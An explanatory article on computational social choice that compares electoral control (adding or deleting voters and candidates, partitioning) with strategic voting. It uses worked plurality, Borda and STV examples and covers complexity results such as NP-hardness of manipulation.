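# Electoral Control and Strategic Voting: How Changing Who Votes or Who Runs Differs from Misreporting Preferences

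## The two attacks and how their difficulty is measured

Manipulation and control are two ways of changing who wins an election. In manipulation, some voters cast ballots that misstate their preferences. In control, every voter votes sincerely, but the organiser changes who may vote, who may stand, or how the voting is divided into rounds and committees. Both are topics in computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science whose researchers study how much computation it takes to run or subvert a voting method.

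Economists studied manipulation first. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem of the 1970s established that, with three or more candidates, practically every voting method other than a dictatorship sometimes rewards a false ballot. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) asked how long a voter needs to find a profitable false ballot when one exists. They found a quick procedure for many familiar methods, but showed that there is probably none for a method that chess federations use to break ties in tournaments. In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?* (1987, published in 1992), they studied the same question for the organiser, and the kinds of control they described are still the standard ones.

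Control has everyday counterparts. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2006), in *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems*, mention vans that carry a party's likely supporters to the polls, advertisements meant to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, the pressure on Ralph Nader to withdraw from the American presidential races of 2000 and 2004, and the redrawing of district boundaries. Some of these tactics are sinister, but not all. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015) uses a voter registration drive aimed at friendly neighbourhoods as its stock example of control by adding voters, and most people would call such a drive ordinary campaigning.

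### Elections and voting rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of ballots. Each ballot is normally a ranking of all the candidates, without ties. Bartholdi and his co-authors used this definition in the 1980s, and *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) still uses it. The definition ignores voters' names. By convention, each ballot is listed separately, so forty identical ballots take up forty lines. Much of what follows depends on this convention, because an algorithm's running time is measured against the length of the list.

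A voting rule takes the candidates and ballots and returns the winner or winners. Many common rules are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and elect whoever has the highest total. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for any other. Veto gives one point for every position except last, so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. Under t-approval, each of a voter's top t candidates gets one point, so plurality is 1-approval. Under t-veto, every candidate except the voter's bottom t gets one point. With m candidates, the Borda rule gives m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

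In approval voting, each voter marks as many candidates as they like, without ranking them, and the candidate with the most marks wins. The t-approval rule instead fixes the number of marks per voter in advance.

A candidate wins a pairwise contest if a strict majority of voters rank that candidate above the opponent. Condorcet voting elects the candidate who wins the pairwise contest against every other candidate, and elects nobody if no such candidate exists. For example, if three voters have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one, so nobody is elected.

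The rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. For example, an election might have nine voters and three candidates, w, p and x. Four voters rank them w, p, x. Three rank them p, x, w. Two rank them x, p, w.

| Rule | w | p | x | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (points) | 4 | 3 | 2 | w |
| Veto, here the same as 2-approval (points) | 4 | 9 | 5 | p |
| Borda (points) | 8 | 12 | 7 | p |
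| Condorcet (pairwise contests won) | 0 | 2 | 1 | p |

Only plurality elects w. Five of the nine voters rank w last, but they split their first-place votes between p and x. Under approval voting, the result would depend on how many candidates each voter approves. If all nine approve only their favourite, the totals match plurality's, and if all nine approve their top two, the totals match veto's.

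### One plurality election under every attack

Suppose these nine people vote by plurality, so w wins with 4 votes to 3 and 2 for the others, and somebody wants p to win.

The two voters who like x best can make p win on their own. If both report p, x, w instead of their true ranking x, p, w, then p has 5 votes and w has 4. They prefer p to w, so lying benefits them. If only one of them lies, p and w tie at 4. The three p-voters cannot help p by lying, since they already rank p first.

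An organiser, whom the literature calls the chair, can get p elected without any false ballot.

| What the chair does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Deletes the candidate x | The two x-voters now count for p: p 5, w 4 |
| Deletes two w-voters | p 3, w 2, x 2 |
| Adds two voters who rank p first | p 5, w 4, x 2 |
| Adds a candidate y, whom two of the w-voters like best | p 3, w 2, x 2, y 2 |
| Sends w and x into a first round, whose winner faces p | x beats w by 5 to 4, then p beats x by 7 to 2 |
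| Puts the three p-voters in one committee and the other six voters in another; the two nominees face all nine voters | The committees nominate p and w, and p beats w by 5 to 4 |

Deleting x doesn't change how any voter ranks the other candidates, but the candidates below x move up, which puts p first on two more ballots. Adding y requires voters to have an opinion of y before y enters the race. Suppose two of the w-voters would rank the four candidates y, w, p, x, and the other seven voters would put y last. While y stays out, the ballots look the same as before, but the chair is assumed to know where each voter would place each possible newcomer.

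In the two-round schemes, the chair partitions either the candidates or the voters. Here p beats each rival head to head, so the chair can get p elected by holding the first round between any two of the three candidates, which keeps all three from meeting in the same round. In a run-off version, the chair splits the candidates into two groups, all voters choose a winner from each group, and the two winners meet. The chair can also split the voters into committees instead. Every scheme needs a rule for first-round ties that either eliminates all tied candidates or advances them all.

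The chair needs to change only one candidate, either by removing x or by adding y. The chair needs to add or remove two voters, however, because adding one p-voter or removing one w-voter only produces a tie.

Control does not necessarily remedy vote-splitting. This chair happens to favour the candidate whom most voters prefer to each rival, but a chair who likes x can delete p. Then x beats w by 5 to 4, although seven of the nine voters prefer p to x.

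Researchers also study a third attack, bribery, in which an outside agent rewrites the ballots of up to k voters. Like manipulation, bribery leaves the candidates and the electorate unchanged, but it lets the attacker choose whose ballots to change.

### The formal problems side by side

To measure how hard an attack is, researchers state it as a yes-or-no question about given data. Adding voters is the form of control most similar to manipulation, since both add new ballots to a fixed list.

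| | Coalitional manipulation | Control by adding voters |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A coalition of n voters | The chair |
| Data | Candidates C; the other voters' ballots V; the number n; a candidate p in C | Candidates C; the registered voters' ballots V; a pool U of unregistered voters' ballots; a limit k; a candidate p in C |
| What stays fixed | C and V | C, V and every single ballot in U |
| What may vary | The content of all n coalition ballots | Which members of U vote |
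| Question | Do n rankings of C exist whose addition to V makes p win? | Do at most k ballots in U exist whose addition to V makes p win? |

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick posed the manipulation question for one voter in 1989, and Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang, in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, extended it to coalitions. The input does not include the coalition's true preferences, so the answer is also yes when the members' honest ballots would elect p. Manipulation in this sense therefore does not require lying, which makes the term slightly broader than in everyday use.

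In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013) compare the difficulty of the two attacks and reduce the difference to two points. Manipulators add exactly a given number of ballots, and they choose what those ballots contain. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick had already made the second point in their control paper. In strategic voting, they wrote, "the voter is free to profess whatever preferences he wishes", whereas the chair can add only preferences from a fixed, known set. They originally wrote of registering "K voters", though they described the chair's aim as keeping the number small. Later authors write "at most k".

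The chair is limited by the preferences of the voters in the pool. For example, the nine voters could stay the same while the pool holds one voter who ranks p first and five who rank x first. If the chair can add at most two voters, p can at most tie w at 4 votes. Two manipulators who joined the same nine voters would both rank p first, and p would win 5 to 4.

Control by adding voters is nearly the same problem as manipulation when the pool of voters is large enough. In the earlier example, two x-voters misreport, so n is 2 and V is the other seven ballots. The matching control problem has the same V, a limit of 2, and a pool with two copies of each of the six possible rankings of w, p and x. This pool contains every pair of ballots the coalition could cast, so the chair can succeed whenever the coalition can. The chair can also add fewer than two ballots, but under a scoring rule this doesn't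 help. A ballot with p on top gives no rival more points than it gives p, so a chair who succeeds with one ballot can also succeed with two by adding another that ranks p first. Under rules based on pairwise contests, the two problems match less closely, because an extra ballot can also decide a contest between two of p's rivals and help one of them.

This pool can be very large. With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, where m! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to m. Three candidates give 6 rankings, five give 120, ten give 3,628,800, and twenty give about 2.4 billion billion. An election with twenty candidates, a hundred voters and two manipulators can be written on a few sheets of paper, but writing out the equivalent pool would take more paper than there is in the world.

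When there are few candidates, neither attack takes much computing. Conitzer and his co-authors point out that voters with equal weight are interchangeable, so only the number of coalition members casting each ranking matters. With m candidates, a coalition of n voters therefore has at most (n + 1)^(m!) joint ballots to try. For three candidates and two manipulators, that bound is 729, and the actual number of combinations is 21. For a fixed m, the bound grows only as a power of n. A chair can search the same way, deciding how many ballots of each ranking to add from the pool.

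In a weighted election, each voter has a positive whole-number weight and counts as that many ballots, as shareholders do. A voter of weight 3 cannot split that weight between different ballots, as three voters of weight 1 could, so, unlike in an unweighted election, it matters which member of a coalition casts which ballot. In weighted control, the limit k conventionally counts voters, not their total weight.

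The remaining control problems follow the same pattern, and *Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) gives a recent version of them. In control by deleting voters, the input is an election, a candidate p and a limit k, and the question is whether removing at most k ballots can make p win. Control by deleting candidates is the same, except that the chair removes candidates instead of ballots. In control by adding candidates, the input also includes a second set of candidates who have not yet entered, the ballots rank both sets together, and the chair may add at most k of the newcomers. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick at first set no limit on newcomers, and remarked that the exact formulation was partly a matter of taste. The limit made no difference to how hard the problem was for plurality and Condorcet voting, the rules they studied. The partition problems also have no limit, because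 the question is whether some division of the candidates or voters makes p win.

### Fast, slow and hard

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the input, such as its square or cube. The size of an election is roughly the number of candidates times the number of ballots. An algorithm whose running time doubles with every additional candidate or voter is exponential, and so counts as slow. The distinction hardly matters for tiny elections, but exponential algorithms soon become too slow to use as elections grow.

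The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm always answers correctly. The class NP contains those where a "yes" can be checked in polynomial time once somebody supplies a solution. Manipulation and the control problems all lie in NP for the rules defined above, because a recount shows whether p wins with a given set of n false ballots or a given list of voters to register. Finding the ballots or the list can be harder. A chair who may register ten voters from a pool of fifty has more than ten billion groups to choose from. Under plurality, the chair can avoid this search by registering voters who rank p first until p leads or the limit is reached, but nobody has found a similar shortcut for some other rules.

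Nobody can yet prove that no shortcut exists, so researchers instead show that one problem is at least as hard as another. They do this with a reduction, which translates a problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly into the new problem, in polynomial time and without changing the answer. A fast algorithm for the new problem would then also solve the old one. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Since the 1970s, researchers have found hundreds of NP-complete problems in scheduling, logic and logistics. A fast algorithm for any one of them would yield fast algorithms for all of them, and P would equal NP.

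*Complexity of Conformant Election Manipulation* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2023) gives a particularly short reduction that bears on the difference between adding exactly k voters and adding at most k. The reduction is from three-dimensional matching, an NP-complete problem. Given three sets of k things each and a list of permitted triples, each containing one member of every set, the problem is to decide whether k of the triples can be chosen so that everything appears exactly once.

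Suppose there are two workers, Ann and Bo, two machines, a lathe and a press, and two shifts, morning and evening. The permitted triples are Ann–lathe–morning, Ann–press–evening, Bo–press–morning and Bo–press–evening. The only way to give each worker a different machine and shift is to put Ann on the lathe in the morning and Bo on the press in the evening. This problem can be turned into a 3-approval election whose candidates are p, two dummies, and Ann, Bo, lathe, press, morning and evening. One registered voter approves p and the dummies. Each permitted triple becomes an unregistered voter who approves the three candidates in it. The chair has to add exactly two of these four voters.

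None of the four approves p, so p finishes with one point. It shares first place only if no other name gets two points, which means the two added voters have no name in common. Two triples with no name in common cover all six names, so the chair can succeed exactly when the staffing problem has a solution. The construction works for any k and any list of triples, so anyone who could always solve the chair's problem quickly could also solve three-dimensional matching quickly.

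If the chair may add at most two voters, the difficulty disappears, since the chair can add nobody and leave p tied for first with the dummies. Under 3-approval, control by adding at most k voters is in P, while control by adding exactly k is NP-complete. In general, a fast algorithm for the exact version also solves the at-most version quickly, since it can be run for exactly 0 voters, then exactly 1, and so on up to k. The converse fails unless P equals NP.

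The difficulty of an attack also depends on whether the attacker can write any ballot. This freedom makes the attacker stronger but enlarges the space they have to search, and which effect is greater depends on the voting rule. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra study manipulators who may only copy ballots that other voters have already cast, which leaves them with something like the chair's pool. Under 4-approval, this restriction turns an easy problem into an NP-complete one. Manipulators who can write any ballot approve p and spread their other approvals over rivals who can receive them without preventing p from winning. Those who must copy have to choose from existing combinations of approvals, and doing so without giving any rival too many is the matching problem again. Under Borda, the same restriction makes the problem easier. Two manipulators who can write any ranking face an NP-complete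 problem, but two who must copy can try every pair of existing ballots.

The m! pool translates every manipulation problem faithfully, at least under scoring rules, but it is not a polynomial-time reduction because writing out the translation takes more than polynomial time in the size of the original election. A result about the difficulty of adding voters therefore does not automatically apply to manipulation, or vice versa, and researchers have to study both attacks for each voting rule.

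NP-hardness describes only the worst case as elections grow, so most elections, or all the ones that matter, could still be easy to attack. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this in their control paper. Strictly speaking, they wrote, one can conclude only that some instances are difficult to control once elections are large enough. They did not claim that a typical election is hard to control, because they did not know what a typical election is. Even the narrower conclusion assumes that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard attack problem in polynomial time on every election, though the best algorithm may be much faster than trying every possible attack.

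### Immune, susceptible, vulnerable, resistant

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick introduced four terms, still in use, for how a voting rule stands up to a given type of control. A rule is immune if that type of control can never make a non-winning candidate win. Otherwise it is susceptible. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the chair can succeed, and resistant if deciding this is NP-hard.

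One example is enough to prove susceptibility, so the nine-voter election shows that plurality is susceptible to every type of control in the table above. It does not show how hard it is for a chair to find such an opportunity in a large election, which depends on the type of control. Plurality is vulnerable to adding voters but resistant to adding candidates. Proving immunity requires a general argument. Condorcet voting, for instance, is immune to adding candidates because if c does not win, some rival ties or beats c in a pairwise contest, and adding candidates does not change that result.

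The chair's problem is computationally easy under both immune and vulnerable rules, but for different reasons. Under an immune rule, the answer is trivial because the chair can never improve c's outcome. Under a vulnerable rule, the chair can sometimes succeed and can quickly tell when. Knowing that a successful attack exists is different from knowing how to carry it out, but Faliszewski and colleagues note in their 2006 survey of plurality, Condorcet and approval voting that each of the fast algorithms behind their vulnerability results also finds the chair's actual move. Researchers use "vulnerable" and "resistant" in the same way for manipulation.

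### What counts as success

The attacks so far have been constructive, meaning that the attacker wants p to win. A destructive attacker wants to stop a named candidate, w, from winning and does not care who wins instead. A destructive chair who deletes candidates may not delete w, since that would trivially stop w from winning.

Whether an attack succeeds can depend on how ties are treated. In the unique-winner model, a constructive attacker succeeds only if p wins alone, and a destructive attacker succeeds if w does not win alone. In the nonunique-winner model, a constructive attacker succeeds if p wins or ties for first place, and a destructive attacker succeeds only if w does neither. Suppose just one x-voter among the nine voters reports p first, so that p and w tie at 4. This tie is a success for the constructive attacker only in the nonunique-winner model, and for the destructive attacker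 only in the unique-winner model.

Work on control has traditionally used the unique-winner model and work on manipulation the nonunique-winner model, mostly because the founding papers did. There are exceptions on both sides; *Axiomatic Tools*, the 2026 paper on control, requires only that the named candidate be a winner. The difficulty is usually the same in both models, but a comparison of the two attacks should use the same model for both, or a difference in how ties are treated may be mistaken for a difference between the attacks.

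The destructive goal is often the easier one. Under a rule that always elects somebody, a chair who adds voters to stop candidate w from winning alone succeeds exactly when some rival wins or ties for first place. The chair can therefore check, for each rival, whether adding voters could make that rival a winner. So a fast algorithm for the constructive problem in the nonunique-winner model, run once per rival, gives a fast algorithm for the destructive problem in the unique-winner model. *Control in Computational Social Choice*, a 2025 survey by Chen, Kaczmarek and colleagues, tabulates the known results on adding and deleting voters and candidates for four rules, and the destructive problem is never harder than the constructive one in those results.

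### What the attacker knows

In the standard definitions, the attacker knows every ballot in advance. Manipulators know how everyone outside the coalition will vote. The chair knows how every registered voter and every unregistered voter in the pool ranks all the candidates, including any who could be added. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick wrote that their assumptions were "not intended to be realistic, but rather to be conservative". They wanted to show that some kinds of control are hard even under assumptions that favor the chair.

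Conitzer and colleagues argue that hardness results for fully informed manipulators carry over to less well-informed ones, because certainty is a special case of uncertainty. If a coalition has only probabilities for the other voters' ballots, the problems it might face include those where each probability is 0 or 1, which are the full-information problems. If those are hard, the wider class that contains them is at least as hard. The same reasoning applies to a chair, but it holds only if the wider class contains the full-information cases. If a chair can never know more than, say, the first choice on each ballot, hardness under full information does not establish how hard the chair's problem is.

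Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang also prove that if manipulation by a weighted coalition is NP-hard under full information, then manipulation by a single unweighted voter who is uncertain about the others' votes is hard too. They add that the converse does not hold.

Results that an attack is easy do not carry over in this way. The fast algorithm for adding voters to a plurality election takes the pool's ballots as input, so a chair who has only a poll of a few hundred people cannot run it. A vulnerable rule may still be safe from a particular chair because the chair lacks information, even though the computational problem is easy.

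## Finding a false ballot that works

To gain from lying, a voter must find a false ballot that produces a better winner than their honest ballot would. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that such ballots exist in some elections under almost every voting rule, but they are much harder to find under some rules than others.

### Why some voter can always gain

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published their theorem independently, in 1973 and 1975. It applies when there are at least three candidates, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule always returns exactly one winner. Every such rule has at least one of these features:

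- One fixed voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.
- Some candidate can never win, whatever the ballots.
- In at least one election, some voter gets a better result by misreporting.

Hardly anyone would accept a dictator or a candidate who cannot win, so in practice every usable rule for three or more candidates sometimes rewards a false ballot. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters under plurality, where ties go to the alphabetically first candidate. One voter votes for a, another for b, and the third truly ranks c > b > a. If the third voter votes honestly, each candidate gets one vote and a wins, which is that voter's worst result. Voting for b instead makes b win.

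Each condition of the theorem matters. With two candidates, majority voting is safe because a false ballot can only help the candidate the voter likes less. Restricting the possible rankings can also prevent useful false ballots. Suppose the candidates lie on a line, such as a range of tax rates, and every voter likes a rate less the further it is from their ideal in either direction. If the rule picks the median voter's ideal rate, a voter whose ideal is below the median can change the result only by claiming an ideal above it, which moves the rate further from what they want. However, a voting rule can't ensure that voters' preferences follow this pattern.

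Randomising the rule doesn't help much either. Gibbard proved in 1977 that the only randomised rules under which voters never gain by lying are lotteries over rules that each either let a single voter decide or allow at most two candidates to win. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is an example. Under some rules that return a set of tied winners, voters cannot gain by lying, given certain assumptions about how they compare sets. However, Conitzer and Walsh point out that the theorem applies again if any fixed procedure is added for choosing one winner from the set.

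The theorem concerns voters who know how everybody else will vote. Newer work considers "obvious" manipulations, roughly those whose advantage a voter could spot without knowing the other ballots, by comparing the best or worst results that lying and honesty might bring. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) extends the idea to coalitions. With at least three voters and three candidates, every rule that always elects a majority's first choice lets some coalition manipulate obviously, except possibly when there are four voters and three candidates.

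These results don't show which false ballot a particular voter should cast, or whether one would work in the election at hand. Bartholdi and colleagues turned that into the computational problem from the previous section, which asks whether, given everybody else's ballots and a candidate p, some ballot makes p win. A voter who can answer this for any p can find the best attainable winner by checking candidates in order of preference until they find one who can be made to win.

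### Building the ballot from the top

With 20 candidates, trying every possible ballot is hopeless. Bartholdi and colleagues found that for many rules the voter can instead fill in a single ballot from the top:

1. Put p first.
2. For the next place, look for any remaining candidate who can stand there without preventing p from winning. Put that candidate there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If at some point no remaining candidate fits, conclude that no ballot can make p win.

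The algorithm is called greedy because it never revises a choice. For example, suppose three voters have already cast Borda ballots over p, a, b and c:

| Ballot | p | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > p > c | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| b > p > c > a | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| a > c > p > b | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

A fourth voter truly ranks p > a > b > c. If they vote honestly, the totals are 7 points for p, 8 for a, 6 for b and 3 for c, so a wins.

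Suppose the voter wants p to win alone. Ranking p first brings p to 7 points. Second place is worth 2 points, which would take a to 8 and b to 7 but c only to 5, so c goes second. Third place is worth 1 point, which would bring a level with p at 7 but b only to 6, so b goes third and a goes last. The ballot p > c > b > a gives p 7 points, a and b 6 each, and c 5.

The search can also fail with the same three ballots. If the fourth voter wants c to win alone, putting c first brings c to 6 points. Second place would then bring p to 6, b to 7 or a to 8, so any candidate placed there would tie or beat c, and the search stops. If a shared victory is enough, the voter can put p second, b third and a last, and all four candidates finish on 6 points.

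With 20 candidates, the algorithm needs at most 190 of these checks: up to 19 for second place, 18 for third, and so on.

### Why a greedy search is enough

It is not obvious that a search which never goes back will find a successful ballot whenever there is one. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that it will if the rule works by giving each candidate a score that meets two conditions, with the other voters' ballots held fixed:

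- **Responsiveness:** the candidate with the highest score wins.
- **Monotonicity:** if one ballot ranks a candidate above all the rivals that another ballot does, and perhaps above more, the candidate's score is at least as high with that ballot.

Monotonicity makes each check reliable. Once a candidate has a place on the ballot, reordering the candidates below does not change which rivals that candidate ranks above, so it cannot change that candidate's score. The voter can therefore test a candidate in second place before deciding who goes third.

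Suppose, for contradiction, that some ballot Q makes p win alone, but the search gets stuck with several candidates still unplaced. Let u be the unplaced candidate whom Q ranks highest. Let P be the ballot formed by putting u in the next open place on the unfinished ballot and filling in the rest in any order.

On P, the only candidates below u are the other unplaced ones. Q also ranks u above all of them, so by monotonicity u scores at least as much with Q as with P. The score of p, in turn, is at least as high with P as with Q, because P ranks p above everybody. Since Q elects p,

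score of p with P ≥ score of p with Q > score of u with Q ≥ score of u with P.

So u could have taken the open place without stopping p from winning, and the search was not stuck. If a shared victory is enough, the same argument works with "≥" in the middle.

Plurality and Borda satisfy both conditions, since moving a candidate up a ballot never lowers that candidate's score. Two rules based on pairwise contests, maximin and Copeland's rule, also satisfy them. A candidate's maximin score is the smallest number of voters who prefer them to any single opponent, and their Copeland score is the number of pairwise contests they win minus the number they lose. Ranking a candidate above one more rival never lowers either score. Combining such scores doesn't prevent manipulation. Bartholdi and colleagues mention a deliberately complicated rule that adds a third of the Borda score, a fifth of the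 Copeland score and two-sevenths of the maximin score, and the greedy search still manipulates it.

### A chess tie-break that defeats the search

One way chess federations break ties is to add up the scores of the opponents each tied player has beaten, so that beating strong players counts for more. Second-order Copeland applies this method to elections, scoring each candidate by the sum of the Copeland scores of the candidates they beat. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a single voter can manipulate the election is NP-complete under this rule, even though counting the votes is easy. The same is true of ordinary Copeland with second-order scores as the tie-break.

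The rule violates monotonicity. Suppose candidate a beats x but loses to z, the other voters are evenly split between x and z, and the last voter ranks a first. If the last voter puts x above z, x gains a win, which raises a's second-order score because a beats x. If the voter puts z above x, a does not get this increase. a's score therefore differs between two ballots that rank a above the same rivals. The voter can no longer check whether a candidate is safe in second place without knowing how the lower part of the ballot will be ordered.

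The hardness proof uses this. It starts from a logic problem made up of clauses, each listing three literals (variables or their negations). The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. This is NP-complete even if every variable appears in exactly four clauses.

Bartholdi and colleagues turn the logical formula into an election with a candidate for each clause, a candidate for each literal, the favourite p and some others to balance the scores. Each variable's candidate is tied with the candidate for its negation. Every other pairwise contest already has a winner by two votes, so the last voter's ballot affects only the ties. With 50 variables, there are about a quadrillion ways to break them.

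The clause candidates tie with p on ordinary Copeland score, which gives a point for each contest won, but each is three points behind p on second-order score. Each clause candidate has beaten exactly three literal candidates, the ones in its clause. It catches up with p if all three win their tied contests, and otherwise stays behind. If we count a literal as true when it loses, p wins alone exactly when every clause contains a true literal. This completes the reduction.

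In this construction, the ballot that elects p may be honest, so Bartholdi and colleagues added a version in which the voter must lie to elect p. The voter truly likes p best, then one clause candidate, then the three literals in that clause. An honest ballot helps those three literals win their tied contests, so the clause candidate ties with p and wins under a fixed tie-breaking order. The voter can do better only by casting a false ballot that elects p, and deciding whether one exists is again NP-complete.

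Like other hardness results, this one covers only the worst case. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that the theorem whose practical importance it was meant to reduce has the same limit, since Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that there are elections in which a voter can gain by lying, not that such elections are common.

### Single transferable vote

Few electorates use second-order Copeland, but millions of people vote under single transferable vote (STV). With one seat to fill, STV is also called instant-runoff voting. The candidate with the fewest first places drops out, each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next remaining name on it, and this repeats until one candidate remains. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) lists Australia, India, Ireland, the UK and the US among the countries that use it. Bartholdi and Orlin proved in 1991 that a single voter's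 manipulation problem is NP-complete under STV too.

Under STV, even the first step of the greedy search, ranking the preferred candidate first, can be a mistake. Suppose 13 people have voted: five rank p first, four rank x > y > p, and four rank y > p > x. If two candidates tie for fewest votes, the alphabetically earlier one drops out. The last voter wants p to win. If she ranks p first, x and y tie with four votes each, x drops out, and y beats p by 8 to 6. If she ranks x first, y drops out instead, its four votes go to p, and p beats x by 9 to 5.

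| | Last ballot starts with p | Last ballot is x > p > y |
|---|---|---|
| First count | p 6, x 4, y 4 | p 5, x 5, y 4 |
| Drops out | x | y |
| Second count | p 6, y 8 | p 9, x 5 |
| Winner | y | p |

Voting for p elects y, and voting for x elects p, because p can beat x but not y in the last round. No ballot with p on top works, so a greedy search that starts by ranking p first would wrongly report that p cannot win. With more candidates, the voter has to influence a sequence of eliminations, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

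As of May 2026, the best exact algorithm for coalitional manipulation of STV takes time proportional to m! × n for m candidates and n voters, according to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026). With ten candidates and a thousand voters, that is about 3.6 billion steps, which a laptop can manage, but raising the number of candidates to twenty increases it to more than 2 × 10²¹.

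Other elimination rules are hard to manipulate for a similar reason. Nanson's rule, which the University of Melbourne used from 1926 to 1982, repeatedly removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score. Baldwin's rule removes only the lowest scorer each time. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2014) proved in *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson's and Baldwin's* that manipulating either rule is NP-complete for a single voter, although manipulating Borda is easy.

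Their proofs use pairs of ballots that give a candidate u one point more than the average, a candidate v one point less, and everyone else the average. Eliminating v removes u's advantage, and eliminating u removes v's disadvantage. Combining many such pairs produces elections in which each elimination changes who is at risk of elimination next, and the voter's ballot has to start the right sequence of eliminations.

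Ranked pairs, which has no eliminations, is also hard for one voter to manipulate. It accepts the pairwise victories from the largest to the smallest, skips any that contradict those already accepted, and elects the candidate at the top of the resulting ranking.

### Two manipulators who must share the work

Members of a coalition must also coordinate their ballots. Under plurality this is trivial, since every member votes for p. Under Borda, all members should rank p first, but they also have to give points to p's rivals, because every place except the last earns points.

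Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011) give a small example in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*. Two sincere voters rank the candidates c > a > b > p and b > c > a > p, so a has 3 points, b has 4, c has 5 and p has none. Two manipulators who both rank p first give p 6 points. If a shared victory is enough, a can gain at most 3 more points, b 2 and c 1. Researchers call these limits the rivals' gaps. The manipulators have to give the rivals 6 points in total (2, 1 and 0 on each ballot), and the gaps also add up to 6, so they must fill every gap exactly.

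They might write one ballot at a time, each time giving the fewest points to the current leader. The first such ballot is p > a > b > c, which leaves a, b and c level on 5 points. Each can gain only one more point if p is to win, but the second ballot has to give one of them 2. This method needs a third manipulator to elect p.

The ballots p > b > a > c and p > a > c > b do work, leaving every candidate on 6 points. After the first ballot, b has 6 points to p's 3, which looks worse than the level position that the other method reaches. A ballot that looks poor on its own can still be right if the other ballot compensates for it.

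Here the two successful ballots are the sincere voters' ballots reversed, with p moved to the top. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (Shen, Tang and Deng, 2020) shows that this method always works for two manipulators against two sincere voters. With m candidates, a ballot and its reversal together give each candidate m − 1 points, and moving p to the top never raises a rival's score. Each rival therefore ends with at most 2(m − 1) points, while p gets at least that many from the manipulators alone. By the same argument, a coalition at least as large as the rest of the electorate can always get p at least a tie for first.

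The problem becomes hard with one more sincere voter. In 2011, Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger proved in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* that Borda manipulation is NP-complete for two manipulators and three sincere voters. Davies and colleagues independently proved hardness for two manipulators the same year. Borda had been the last prominent rule for which the complexity of manipulation by an unweighted coalition was unknown.

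Both proofs start from an NP-complete number puzzle. Given q target numbers that add up to q(q + 1), can someone write the numbers 1 to q in two orders so that the first entries add up to the first target, the second entries to the second target, and so on? For the targets 3, 4 and 5, the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 work.

In the version by Davies and colleagues, each target becomes the gap of one rival. A front-runner has no gap at all, so both manipulators have to put the front-runner last, and a candidate far behind the rest can safely take second place on both ballots. The targets 3, 4 and 5 give this election:

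| Candidate | Gap | Points from first manipulator | Points from second manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | – | 5 | 5 |
| Candidate far behind | at least 10 | 4 | 4 |
| a | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| c | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Front-runner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rivals a, b and c have to take at least 12 points in total, and their gaps add up to 12, so each must take exactly as many points as its gap. The manipulators can elect p exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

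The proof by Betzler and colleagues needs only three sincere voters but many extra candidates, while this one needs a single extra candidate and many more sincere voters. Neither proof covers every larger coalition. Betzler and colleagues noted that the problem would be hard for any fixed coalition size above two if a conjecture about the puzzle with more than two orders were true, but the conjecture was unproved at the time.

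Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had already proved that writing ballots one at a time, the method that failed above, never takes more than one manipulator beyond the minimum. So if n manipulators can elect p, a coalition of n + 1 can quickly find ballots that do so. When the method succeeds with n + 1 manipulators, it is still hard to determine whether n would be enough.

Maximin is also harder for coalitions, since the greedy search solves the problem for one manipulator but it is NP-hard for two. A coalition that only wants to stop a candidate w from winning avoids the balancing problem. Under a scoring rule, its members can try each rival in turn, putting that rival first and w last on every ballot. Horn, Nüsken and colleagues (2025), in *Skating System Unveiled*, found the same contrast in a rule modelled on how judges rank couples in ballroom dancing finals. For coalitions of voters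 with different weights, electing a chosen candidate is NP-complete, but blocking one takes polynomial time.

### Rules with only a few point values

Borda gives a different number of points for every place on the ballot, while plurality, veto, t-approval and t-veto use only two values, 0 and 1. *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules* (Hemaspaandra and Schnoor, 2018) proved that the coalition problem is in P for every scoring rule that keeps the number of distinct point values below a fixed limit, however many candidates stand.

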